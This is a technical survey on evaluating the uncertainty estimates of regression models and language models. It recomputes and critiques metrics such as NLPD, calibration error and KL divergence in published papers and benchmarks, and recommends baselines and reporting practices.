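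A year later, Zerva and colleagues made the uncertainty–error correlation their main indicator. These are their averages over three language pairs with expert annotations:

| Model | Accuracy correlation | Uncertainty–error correlation | ECE | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 0.377 | undefined | 0.055 | 2.090 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.179 | 0.024 | 1.686 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.479 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 2.631 |
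| Predicted variance | 0.445 | 0.307 | 0.041 | 2.264 |
| Predicted variance with dropout | 0.445 | 0.311 | 0.037 | 1.614 |
| Trained on annotator disagreement | 0.443 | 0.296 | 0.046 | 2.595 |
| Separate model of the errors | 0.377 | 0.285 | 0.039 | 1.778 |

The two predicted-variance models have almost the same correlations, but their NLPDs differ by 0.65 nats. Overconfidence is the main problem in the models with poor NLPDs. The ensemble's mean predicted variance was 0.236, so its NLPD of 2.631 implies a mean z² of at least 4.9. Measured in predicted standard deviations, its root-mean-square error was therefore more than two. The constant-variance baseline was also overconfident, with a mean z² of at least 3.3, so beating it is a weak test.

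It makes sense to choose a model by its uncertainty–error correlation if users will only rank translations. If they will use the stated intervals, the table gives a strong reason to prefer predicted variance with dropout over predicted variance alone, even though their correlations differ by only 0.004.

### Whether accuracy should come first

Wang, Beck and colleagues list the accuracy correlation first among their metrics and say it is vital to assess accuracy regardless of the uncertainty estimate. A reader who follows this order compares accuracy before looking at calibration error or NLPD.

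The rule works well as a filter. It detects the input-blind forecaster, which calibration error does not, and it ranks the too-narrow forecaster higher, which a single scaling factor can fix.

Correlation works less well for choosing between models. If we add 1 to every mean the ideal forecaster predicts, its accuracy correlation is still 0.873, but its NLPD rises to 2.386, which is worse than the input-blind forecaster's. The mean error would reveal this bias, so it is worth reporting with the correlation.

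The accuracy correlation also depends on the range of the test set. If m had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, the ideal forecaster's correlation would fall from 0.873 to 0.41, while its errors and its NLPD of 1.275 would stay the same. If m were 0 for every input, the correlation would be undefined, but the ideal forecaster's NLPD would still be 0.187 nats lower than the pooled forecaster's, because its predicted uncertainty would still reflect how hard each input is.

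To weigh accuracy against the quality of the uncertainties, we can convert the correlation into nats. Fit a straight line from the predicted means to the outcomes, and give every prediction the same standard deviation. The remaining variance is 1 − r² times the variance of the outcomes. Compared with a single Gaussian that ignores the input, NLPD therefore improves by

−½ log(1 − r²).

| Accuracy correlation | 0.377 | 0.479 | 0.7 | 0.873 |
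|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in nats | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Someone choosing by accuracy alone from Zerva and colleagues' table would pick the ensemble. It scores 0.479 for accuracy, against 0.377 for the constant-variance baseline. That advantage is equivalent to only about 0.05 nats, while the ensemble's NLPD is 0.54 nats worse than the baseline's. Rescaling might recover much of that loss, but as published, the ensemble has the worst NLPD of the seven models.

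The same difference in correlation matters more when the correlations are high. An increase of 0.01 adds about 0.037 nats near a correlation of 0.873 but only 0.005 near 0.4. Accuracy therefore deserves priority when the models' correlations are high or differ widely. When they are low and close together, as in this table, differences in the predicted uncertainties can easily matter more.

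## Reading a published table that reports all the metrics

Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper on the USTS corpus reports correlation, ECE, NLPD and KL divergence for the same models, which few papers do. The models use language encoders from 2019 or earlier, so their scores have little bearing on current systems, but the same difficulties arise in interpreting the scores of newer models.

### The task and the models

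The models predict how similar two Chinese sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. The 14,951 sentence pairs come from TED talks and two older collections, one for inference and one for paraphrase. Wang and colleagues call a pair contentious if its first four ratings had a standard deviation above 0.5, and uncontroversial otherwise. The 6,051 contentious pairs have 19 ratings each, and the 8,900 uncontroversial ones have four.

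The two types of model that predict uncertainty are:

- **BERT with dropout.** BERT reads both sentences together, and a small network on top predicts the score. Monte Carlo dropout supplies the mean and standard deviation.
- **A Gaussian process.** Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a vector separately. The Gaussian process then predicts a mean and a standard deviation from the two vectors, based on how close they are to training examples.

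Wang and colleagues trained both types of model on several datasets. The rows below show results on contentious test pairs. The BERT model shown here was trained on contentious pairs, while the Gaussian process was trained on the Chinese version of STS-B, an older similarity benchmark.

| Model | Correlation | ECE | NLPD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with dropout | 0.809 | 0.046 | 0.442 | 6.073 |
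| Gaussian process | 0.675 | 0.148 | −0.11 | 0.555 |

BERT is better on correlation and ECE, and the Gaussian process is better on NLPD and KL divergence.

### Recovering the formulas

Wang and colleagues describe the metrics in words but give no formulas for them. The published numbers settle most of the details.

The ECE is probably the weighted sum of squared quantile gaps that Wang, Beck and colleagues used a year earlier. Another BERT model in the table has an ECE of 1.298, which is consistent with a sum over nine levels with a weight of 1 each. The earlier paper's values are also consistent with this.

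The table's NLPD omits the constant ½ log 2π, which is about 0.919. The Gaussian process's standard deviations lie mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, so the log of a typical one is at least −0.69. If the constant were included, its NLPD would be at least 0.23 even with no errors, but the published value is −0.11. Adding the constant to the table's two NLPDs gives 1.36 and 0.81.

For the KL divergence, let σ_H be the standard deviation of a pair's ratings, σ_M the model's standard deviation, and d the model's error on the mean rating. If the human distribution comes first,

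KL = log(σ_M/σ_H) + (σ_H² + d²)/(2σ_M²) − ½.

If NLPD uses the mean rating as the outcome and omits the constant, it is log σ_M + d²/(2σ_M²) for each pair. Subtracting it gives

KL − NLPD = σ_H²/(2σ_M²) − log σ_H − ½.

We can test the formula on two models whose mean standard deviations Wang and colleagues report: the Gaussian process above (0.54) and a BERT model trained on all the datasets together (0.20). The human mean is 0.56. The formula predicts a difference of 0.62 for the Gaussian process and 4.0 for BERT, and the published differences are 0.67 and 4.7. The published differences should be somewhat higher because the standard deviations vary from pair to pair.

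Putting the model's distribution first instead would give this BERT model a KL divergence of about 0.9, but the published value is 5.401. The NLPD also cannot be an average over individual ratings, because it would then differ from the KL divergence by the same amount for every model, and in the table it does not.

Wang and colleagues do not report standard deviations for the BERT model in the table above, but the formula also gives an estimate of their typical size. The model's KL divergence exceeds its NLPD by 5.63, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 0.17.

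### Why the metrics disagree

BERT has the better correlation because its means are more accurate. Its NLPD and its standard deviation of 0.17 imply a typical error of about 0.35 points, compared with 0.54 for the Gaussian process. These are rough estimates, since they assume that each model's standard deviation is the same for every pair.

BERT has a worse NLPD than the Gaussian process because its typical error is about twice its predicted standard deviation. The Gaussian process makes larger errors, but its predicted standard deviation of 0.54 matches their typical size almost exactly.

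BERT's ECE is consistent with this, even though it is low. A Gaussian model would get the same sum of squares, 0.046, if its standard deviations were about two thirds of the correct size, and its 80% intervals would then contain only 60% of the mean ratings. NLPD suggests even greater overconfidence than ECE does, probably because a few pairs combine a very small standard deviation with a large error.

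The Gaussian process has the higher ECE even though its average width is right. This would be explained by means that are all about 0.2 points too high. Wang and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on STS-B tended to overrate the similarity of USTS pairs, so the Gaussian process may have learned the same bias. With a shift of that size, its 80% intervals would still contain about 80% of the mean ratings. The one-sided ECE penalizes this bias, but an ECE based on central intervals would therefore probably favour the Gaussian process.

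KL divergence compares each prediction with the spread of individual ratings, which is much wider than BERT's predictions. Of BERT's 6.07 nats, about 3.9 come from its narrow standard deviations and 2.2 from errors in its means. The Gaussian process's average standard deviation of 0.54 is close to the human 0.56, so the difference in average width adds almost nothing to its KL divergence. About 0.5 of its 0.555 nats come from errors in its means.

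BERT's predicted standard deviation would have to be about 0.35 to describe its errors on the mean rating, but about 0.67 to describe the individual ratings, because it would then have to cover both the disagreement among the ratings and BERT's own errors. NLPD favors the smaller value and KL divergence the larger.

### Whether the models track disagreement

The Gaussian process's low KL divergence could suggest that it predicts more uncertainty for the pairs people disagree about. Wang and colleagues checked this by correlating the predicted standard deviations with the human ones across pairs. For BERT, they used the model trained on all the datasets.

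| | Uncontroversial pairs | Contentious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| BERT, mean standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian process, mean standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| BERT, spread correlation | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian process, spread correlation | −0.07 | −0.05 |

The Gaussian process does not track disagreement at all, and its predicted uncertainty is even higher for uncontroversial pairs than for contentious ones. Its average uncertainty on contentious pairs matches the human average by coincidence. BERT has the higher spread correlation on both sets, although its KL divergence on contentious pairs is almost ten times that of the Gaussian process.

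The design of the Gaussian process helps explain this. As Wang, Beck and colleagues describe it, the method assumes the same observation noise for every input. Its uncertainty can therefore vary only with an input's distance from the training data, which may be unrelated to how much people disagree.

Rating noise can't explain such low correlations on contentious pairs. With 19 raters per pair, a perfect model would have a spread correlation of about 0.66 even if the true spreads varied by only 15% of their mean. But the way Wang and colleagues chose the sentences may have lowered BERT's correlation. They kept TED pairs only if an English BERT model with dropout gave them a standard deviation of at least 0.16, and these pairs make up 63% of the corpus. Removing the pairs on which a similar model was confident leaves less variation to correlate.

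Tracking disagreement on the contentious pairs also lowers KL divergence only slightly, because the human standard deviations for those pairs are all fairly similar. After subtracting the effects of average width and errors in the means, only about 0.05 of the Gaussian process's 0.555 nats remain. That is roughly the most its KL divergence could fall if it matched each pair's spread instead of the average.

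On uncontroversial pairs, the Gaussian process's KL divergence is 2.215. The average widths and errors alone would give a KL divergence of only about 0.9. Most of the rest probably comes from pairs whose four raters gave nearly identical scores, since KL divergence grows without limit as the human standard deviation approaches zero. The first four ratings had standard deviations as low as 0.0, so the software probably replaced zeros with a small number. A different number would change every model's KL divergence by about the same amount, so the choice affects comparisons with other papers more than those within the table.

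### Baselines that would have settled the question

Wang and colleagues include models that predict only a score, but no simple baselines for the uncertainty. We can use the estimates above to work out roughly what such baselines would have scored on contentious pairs. The last three rows below are estimates that assume Gaussian errors.

| Prediction | Correlation | ECE | NLPD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
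| BERT with dropout, as published | 0.809 | 0.046 | 0.442 | 6.073 |
| Gaussian process, as published | 0.675 | 0.148 | −0.11 | 0.555 |
| BERT's means, standard deviation always 0.56 | 0.809 | 0.06 | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian process's means, standard deviation always 0.56 | 0.675 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.52 |
| Same Gaussian for every pair | undefined | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

With a constant standard deviation, BERT's predictions would be better than the Gaussian process's on all four metrics. Even if BERT's typical error were 0.45 instead of the estimated 0.35, its NLPD would be −0.26 and its KL divergence 0.37, both still better than the Gaussian process's. The apparent conflict between accuracy and uncertainty in the two published rows therefore comes from dropout's narrow standard deviations, which a constant estimated from training data could replace.

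The Gaussian process would score about as well or slightly better with the same constant in place of its own standard deviations, which therefore add nothing useful on these pairs.

The last row of the table is for a forecaster that doesn't use the sentences. Its scores depend on the standard deviation of the mean ratings across pairs, which we can estimate from the Gaussian process's results. A model with a correlation of 0.675 has a typical error of at least √(1 − 0.675²), or 0.74, times that standard deviation. The Gaussian process's typical error is 0.54, so the standard deviation is at most 0.54/0.74, or about 0.73. Combining this with the human spread of 0.56 within each pair gives a total standard deviation of √(0.73² + 0.56²) = 0.92 for individual ratings. A Gaussian of that width has a KL divergence of about log(0.92/0.56) = 0.50 nats, or 0.53 once we allow for differences in human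 spread between pairs.

So the best KL divergence in the published table is no better than that of a forecaster that ignores its input. NLPD does separate the Gaussian process from that forecaster, because the Gaussian process gets a better NLPD by predicting the mean ratings. A reader who saw only the KL column could easily take 0.555 as a sign that the model had captured human opinion.

Two more baselines would have helped. One is to shuffle a model's standard deviations among the pairs while keeping its means in place. If the scores don't get worse, the standard deviations contain no information about particular pairs. The other is a second panel of people, but it has to be large. For 100 contentious pairs, Wang and colleagues compared 19 people reading the Chinese sentences with five native English speakers reading translations, and found an average KL divergence of 0.94. The Gaussian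 process's 0.555 is lower, but sampling noise from a panel of only five inflates the 0.94.

### Is trustworthiness "orthogonal" to accuracy?

The results for uncontroversial pairs, sorted here by NLPD, do not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that "being trustworthy is orthogonal to being accurate". They drew that conclusion because ECE and NLPD do not mirror either the correlations or the KL divergences.

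| Model and training data | Correlation | ECE | NLPD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, STS-B | 0.723 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 2.215 |
| Gaussian process, untuned sentence vectors | 0.709 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 2.233 |
| Gaussian process, all datasets | 0.707 | 0.098 | 0.268 | 2.578 |
| Gaussian process, uncontroversial pairs | 0.683 | 0.137 | 0.651 | 3.050 |
| BERT, all datasets | 0.861 | 0.060 | 0.898 | 4.434 |
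| BERT, uncontroversial pairs | 0.856 | 0.054 | 1.079 | 4.587 |
| BERT, STS-B | 0.755 | 1.296 | 10.55 | 13.95 |

NLPD and KL divergence rank the seven models in the same order. On contentious pairs the two rankings differ, but their rank correlation is still 0.75. The agreement is unsurprising because both metrics contain the same penalty for errors in the mean, d²/(2σ_M²).

Within each type of model, the more accurate versions generally also have better NLPDs. Accuracy and NLPD seem unrelated only when we combine the two types, because BERT is more accurate than the Gaussian processes but much more overconfident. On STS-B, however, the two most accurate Gaussian processes have the worst NLPDs of the four.

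The results do support the weaker conclusion that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. When both types had the same training data, BERT had the higher correlation in eight of nine comparisons, and in seven of those eight it also had the worse NLPD. But the two types differ in their encoder and their method of estimating uncertainty, so the table can't show whether accuracy itself has anything to do with the poor NLPDs. Giving both types the same method, or the same constant standard deviation, would have separated the two effects.

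"Orthogonal" is also the wrong word for NLPD as a metric, since NLPD partly measures accuracy. The claim is more reasonable for ECE.

### Later uses of the metrics and the question

Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *UPLME*, adopted the metrics of Wang, Beck and colleagues and their rule that correlation comes first. Their model predicts how much empathy a person felt after reading a news article from the essay the person wrote about it. They compared it with UCVME, an earlier method that trains two networks to give matching uncertainty estimates. The results below are medians of three training runs, measured on a test set of 83 essays.

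| Model | Correlation | Root mean square error | ECE | NLPD | Mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCVME | 0.587 | 1.337 | 0.571 | 2,085,043 | 0.001 |
| UPLME | 0.623 | 1.322 | 0.376 | 10.775 | 0.268 |

Hasan and colleagues correctly conclude that UPLME estimates uncertainty better than UCVME, but UCVME is a very weak baseline here. If UPLME's means had a constant standard deviation of 1.32, equal to their typical error, the NLPD would be log 1.32 + 0.5 = 0.78, or 1.70 with the constant ½ log 2π, both far better than 10.775. In practice one would estimate the standard deviation on validation data, which would make the result slightly worse, but not by enough to close the gap.

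Putting correlation first also obscures a drawback in their test of data augmentation, which doubled the training set by replacing some words with synonyms. Augmentation raised the correlation from 0.423 to 0.607, which Hasan and colleagues count as an improvement. But the ECE rose from 0.201 to 0.388 and the NLPD from 3.4 to 13.2. The mean variance halved, from 0.504 to 0.248, while the typical error fell only from 1.45 to 1.34, so the model became more accurate but also more overconfident.

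*Beyond Averages* (Benito-Santos and Ghajari, 2025) builds on the USTS study of disagreement but uses 7,890 English sentence pairs with individual ratings. Benito-Santos and Ghajari trained one version of the language model RoBERTa on mean ratings and another on the individual ratings. To get a distribution from the first version, they placed a Gaussian around each predicted score. They measured how far the predicted distributions were from the human ratings with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other.

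The model trained on individual ratings scored 0.0342, worse than the 0.0311 of the model trained on mean ratings, but recalibration improved its score to 0.0296, the best in the study. A simple Gaussian around a point prediction was therefore a strong competitor, as the USTS estimates would suggest.

However, Benito-Santos and Ghajari fitted a separate Gaussian width for each group of pairs, and grouped the pairs by their most common rating and by how much the raters disagreed. The model therefore received information at test time about the disagreement it was supposed to predict. The recalibrated model used the same groups, which may also have improved its predicted scores, since the groups depend on the most common rating. Benito-Santos and Ghajari acknowledge that this information is unavailable for new sentences, and suggest predicting the group or using one setting for all pairs. Using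 one Gaussian width for all pairs would provide the constant baseline missing from the USTS table.

The near-zero spread correlations on USTS also don't rule out predicting disagreement from text, because none of those models were trained to predict it. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trained models to predict the variance of people's ratings and found a moderate positive correlation between predicted and observed variance. Models trained to predict the whole distribution of ratings did about as well, if their training objective accounted for the distance between ratings. Items on which raters took opposing sides were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated how divided the raters were.

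## Choosing what to report and checking someone else's report

Different metrics favour different models, so researchers should begin an evaluation by stating how people will use the predictions and choosing a primary metric that suits that use. Doing this before they see any test scores also prevents them from picking whichever metric favours their own model.

### Matching the metric to the use

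| Use of the predictions | Primary metric | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the stated probabilities | NLPD | Calibration error and a calibration plot, to show whether wrong widths explain a poor score |
| Choosing items for human review | Error found or removed within the review budget | Uncertainty–error correlation, beside its simulated reference |
| Imitating the spread of human opinion | KL(human‖model), or log loss on individual ratings | Entropy or spread correlation, to show whether the model finds the disputed items |

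Some people use predicted probabilities to make decisions, such as inspecting a part when its predicted chance of failure is too high. NLPD suits this use because it assesses the whole distribution, and CRPS is an alternative if rare large misses should not dominate the score. If the costs of the decisions are known, their average is a better primary metric than either. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and a missed failure costs 50, so inspecting is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 2%. Applying this rule to the test set and adding up the costs shows directly which model is more useful. However, the rule depends on the tail of the distribution, where test data are scarce. About 20 of 1,000 outcomes should fall below the predicted 2% quantile, but a calibrated model could easily produce anything from 12 to 28.

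Lail compared rules for choosing which ChaosNLI items to review by measuring how much error each rule removed. A language-model judge predicted the distribution of people's labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items for expert labelling. Lail's method, which estimates where the judge is ignorant, removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing the items with the highest entropy removed 8.2 (a difference of 6.8, 95% interval 1.7 to 11.9). But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so most of the gain was available without modelling the judge's ignorance.

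The judge's stated confidence was a poor predictor of its errors. In a second experiment, it predicted the rolls of weighted dice. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the dice and 0.4 when its only information was that they were weighted, but its error was almost the same in both cases.

A model that predicts a panel's mean rating rather than the spread of individual ratings belongs in the first row of the table, with the mean rating as the outcome.

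### A minimum report

An evaluation should include at least the following:

- the formula for each metric, with its levels or bins, the base of the logarithm, the Gaussian constant and the order of the arguments in KL divergence;
- the units of the target, the reference, the number of raters and the treatment of unusable outputs;
- a constant-spread baseline with the model's own means;
- an input-blind baseline;
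- every metric before and after the same one-factor recalibration, with the factor fitted on validation data;
- a calibration plot;
- bootstrap intervals for the differences between models.

Unusable responses can change a comparison between language models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and recorded their stated confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in about 19% of its responses. Their stated rule is to replace such a response with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving it out would unfairly favor models that refuse difficult questions.

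For regression, the simplest calibration plot shows the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile against the quantile's level. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. For the too-narrow forecaster, 26% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 74% below the 90% quantile, so its curve is too flat in the middle. For the too-wide forecaster, the shares are 0.5% and 99.5%, so its curve is too steep there. If the predicted means are all too high or all too low, the whole curve lies on one side of the diagonal. A second plot, which compares actual with predicted error size in bins of predicted standard deviation, reveals errors that cancel out in the first plot.

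A paired bootstrap shows whether a difference between two models could be due to the choice of test items:

1. Draw N items at random from the N test items, with replacement.
2. Compute the metric for both models on those items and take the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

Using the same items for both models matters because some items are hard for every model. For the ideal and too-wide forecasters, treating the two NLPDs as independent would double the standard error of their difference, from 0.017 to 0.034 on 1,000 points. If several items come from the same document or patient, the bootstrap should draw whole documents or patients.

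Bootstrap intervals for a single model's calibration error need more care, because resampling adds noise, which raises the measured error. A calibrated model with an expected gap of 0.010 on 1,000 points would have an average gap of about 0.014 across its bootstrap samples. Pernot uses a bias-corrected bootstrap and checks whether the interval contains the value expected of a calibrated model.

### The five forecasters, filled in

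The table below gives NLPD in nats, including the Gaussian constant, the mean absolute central gap over all levels, and KL divergence from the true distribution. The ± values are approximate 95% margins for 1,000 test points, and the other values are for unlimited data.

| Forecaster | NLPD | Difference from constant-spread baseline | NLPD after scaling | Central gap, before and after | Uncertainty–error correlation | KL |
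|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.275 | −0.26 ± 0.04 | 1.275 | 0, 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Pooled | 1.462 | −0.07 ± 0.02 | 1.462 | 0, 0 | undefined | 0.187 |
| Too-wide | 1.593 | +0.06 ± 0.05 | 1.275 | 0.205, 0 | 0.51 | 0.318 |
| Too-narrow | 2.082 | +0.55 ± 0.14 | 1.275 | 0.205, 0 | 0.51 | 0.807 |
| Input-blind | 2.248 | +0.72 ± 0.06 | 2.248 | 0, 0 | undefined | 0.973 |
| Constant-spread baseline | 1.531 | 0 | 1.531 | 0.07, 0.07 | undefined | 0.256 |

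Apart from the ideal forecaster, the pooled forecaster is the best choice for a user who must use the predictions as they are. The too-narrow and too-wide forecasters don't even beat the constant-spread baseline, but either is a better choice than the pooled forecaster for a user who can rescale the predictions or only needs to rank items for review.

### Warning signs

Researchers may have chosen their headline metric after seeing the results if it doesn't match the stated use, or if they report calibration error without NLPD, although the same predictions give both. The best check is to recompute the missing metrics from the published predictions. If the predictions aren't published, a reader can compare the headline metric with the one in the research group's earlier papers. The choice matters because recalibration nearly always improves some metrics and worsens others, as Wibbeke and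 colleagues found.

Bolding the lowest ECE is misleading when the models differ in accuracy. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a better ECE than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141), but Opus has better accuracy (74.5% against 70.8%) and a better Brier score (0.149 against 0.183). The check is to compare each model's Brier score with a(1 − a), the score it would get by always reporting its accuracy a as its confidence. This baseline is 0.190 for Opus and 0.207 for Sonnet. Opus improves on its baseline by 0.041 and Sonnet by 0.024, so Opus's confidence is also more informative.

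The same check corrects a conclusion in the paper. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count five models as worse than random guessing because their Brier scores exceed 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence. That guesser's score is low because they are usually wrong and state low confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, with a Brier score of 0.191, but it answers 67% of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 67% would score 0.220, so its stated confidence is informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.213, almost the same as its constant baseline of 0.212, so its stated confidence is not informative.

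NLPD values from different datasets are comparable only after subtracting, for each dataset, the NLPD of a baseline that ignores the inputs. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on house prices, where the baseline scores 1.0, and 2.0 on temperatures, where the baseline scores 3.5. The model's NLPD is higher on temperatures, but it improves on the baseline by 1.5 nats there and by only 0.1 nats on house prices.

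Recalibrating with one fitted scale factor makes the mean squared error, in units of the predicted variance, exactly 1 on the data used for the fit. With separate validation and test sets of 1,000 points each, the test value would typically differ from 1 by about 0.06, even for Gaussian errors. A test value of 1.000 is therefore a reason to ask whether the researchers fitted the factor on the test data. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adjusting a model's probabilities without labels, but its guarantee of improvement requires a second model that is already well calibrated.

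### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmarks for language models often ask for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, reports accuracy and a root-mean-square calibration error:

RMSCE = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) · (acc(b) − conf(b))² ).

Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE. Bin size also varies between papers that use this formula. *AugMix* (2019) sorts the predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin, *AssertBench* (2025) puts 50 in each, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026) sets the same parameter to 40. If each bin holds β predictions, all with a probability p of being correct, even a calibrated model scores about √(p(1 − p)/β). For p = 0.5, this is 5 percentage points with bins of 100 and 8 with bins of 40. A larger test set doesn't reduce this error, because the bins stay the same size.

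Low accuracy leaves more room for overconfidence, so calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises. In the original *Humanity's Last Exam* results, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89. In late November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. For a model that always gave 92% confidence, the same gain in accuracy would have cut calibration error from 89 to 37, even though its confidence scores would be no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

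The metric is more useful for comparing models of equal accuracy. Two entries on the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. The Brier score is always at least the square of this calibration error, so the second entry's is at least about 0.26. Assigning 46% confidence to every one of its answers would score 0.249, so by the Brier score, users would do better to assume 46% than to use that model's stated confidence.

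The leaderboard gives no intervals for calibration error. For accuracy, it counts one model as significantly better than another only if their 95% intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference. The intervals for the sixth and seventh entries, at 44.32% and 40.56%, overlap. If their errors were independent, the interval for the difference would still exclude zero, running from about 1.0 to 6.5 points. Pairing the answers by question would probably narrow it.

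The choice of questions also affects the scores. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had failed, which removed many questions that similar models would have answered correctly with high confidence. Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. If 10% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would have a calibration error of 10 percentage points. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, measures how such flaws bias accuracy and calibration.

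*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% has a calibration error of 0, while one that is always right and states 0% has an error of 100%. The Brier score has the same weakness. Kong and colleagues use a loss that avoids it. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the stated confidence, the loss is

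(c − r)² − r.

The average loss is the Brier score minus the accuracy, and its minimum is −1. The always-wrong model gets 0. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both have a Brier score of 0.103, but Gemini has the lower average loss, −0.724 against −0.657, because it answers more questions correctly.

### The July 2026 case against calibration alone

Matta, Naphade and Zou (July 2026) argued in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is not enough to make stated confidence trustworthy. Their simplest example is a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Like the input-blind forecaster, this model has a calibration error of 0.

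One of their own results resembles the always-wrong case. On a sample of short factual questions, the small open model LLaMA-3.2-3B has a calibration error of 0.000 for its stated confidence. Its other scores suggest it stated 0% confidence every time and never answered correctly.

Calibration also depends on the choice of questions, since a model may be calibrated on a whole benchmark but miscalibrated on part of it. Matta and colleagues illustrate this with the questions that the model gets wrong, which is an unfair test because even an ideal forecaster would look overconfident on them. Subsets such as topics are better examples because evaluators can define them before seeing the answers.

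Their last objection is that a calibrated model can still violate the laws of probability, for example by giving high confidence to two answers that can't both be right. Their proposed replacement, called C1, has three groups of tests:

- Structural coherence requires that confidences in competing answers sum to one, that confidence in a two-step question equals the product of the confidences in its steps, and that an easier question never gets less confidence than a harder one that implies it.
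- Faithfulness requires the same confidence when the question or answer is rephrased.
- Usefulness combines calibration error with AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

Matta and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining confidence from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The model stated a probability, judged whether its answer was true, or answered 16 times, with the share of matching answers used as its confidence. Repeated answering had the lowest calibration error, 0.251 against at least 0.700 for the others, and the highest AUROC, 0.825 against at most 0.596. But on 31% of two-step questions, it produced higher confidence for the full question than for the second step, even though the prompt for the second step supplied the correct answer to the first.

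The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose someone wrongly believes that Ann directed a film and is 90% sure that the director was born in Paris, where Ann was born. If told that Bob directed it, they may be only 40% sure where he was born. The test counts this as a violation, although their beliefs are consistent and they were only wrong about the director. Sampling noise also adds violations. If the true shares of matching answers were 70% for the full question and 80% for its second step, about a fifth of the questions would still show a violation with 16 samples each.

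A model can also pass the coherence tests for two-step questions and for rephrasing trivially, by stating 100% for every answer. Stated probabilities violated the easier-question rule only 4.9% of the time, which Matta and colleagues attribute to nearly all the probabilities being close to 1.

Asking an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average departure from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144. This contradicts the abstract's claim that interventions that lower calibration error leave structural violations unchanged. The evidence therefore doesn't show that calibration and coherence are unrelated.

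These objections are good reasons not to report calibration error alone, but it is still worth including, as C1 does. AUROC stays the same if a model halves all its confidences, so it can't show whether a rule such as "answer only above 90%" is safe. Calibration error can show this if it is computed on questions like those the model will face. Accuracy and AUROC also depend on the question set, as calibration error does. A better report for language models would give accuracy, the Brier score beside its constant baseline, AUROC, and calibration error for each topic.

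### Judges that output score distributions

A language model used as a judge can assign a probability to each possible score. Researchers use the resulting distribution either to get a better single score or to imitate the spread of human ratings, and the evaluation should match the purpose.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) studies how to get a score from a judge's distribution, for example by taking the mean instead of the most likely score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, combine the distributions of several judges, weighting the judges differently for each example. The resulting scores' rank correlation with the reference scores was on average 0.039 higher than the best single judge's, with gains in 12 of 16 comparisons. Rank correlation is a suitable measure for a final score, but it doesn't test whether the combined distribution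 is calibrated.

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to imitate human ratings and evaluated them with KL(human‖model) and agreement with the majority label. They read only the judge's five most likely tokens and call the rest negligible, with probabilities often below 10⁻⁶. But if one of five raters chose a label to which the judge gave a probability of 10⁻⁶, that label alone would add 2.4 nats to the item's KL divergence. They also trained against deliberately altered rating distributions, because a few raters give only a rough estimate of opinion. This may make the judge more robust, but the test distributions come from equally few raters.

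*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) reports the average of the same divergence alongside two correlations and the mean squared error of the final score. It calls the divergence "Score Distribution Divergence", so readers have to find the formula to recognize it.

The evaluation by Lyu and colleagues is more complete. They adjusted the internal activations of frozen judges and tested them on 14 sets of human judgements. Their main metric was the Jensen–Shannon distance, with natural logarithms. They also report rank correlation and a proper score, which is the Brier score for unordered labels and the ranked probability score for ordered ratings. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities, so near misses get smaller penalties. If a rater gives 4 out of 5, a judge certain of 5 gets a penalty of 1 and a judge certain of 1 gets a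 penalty of 3, whereas log loss would be infinite for both.

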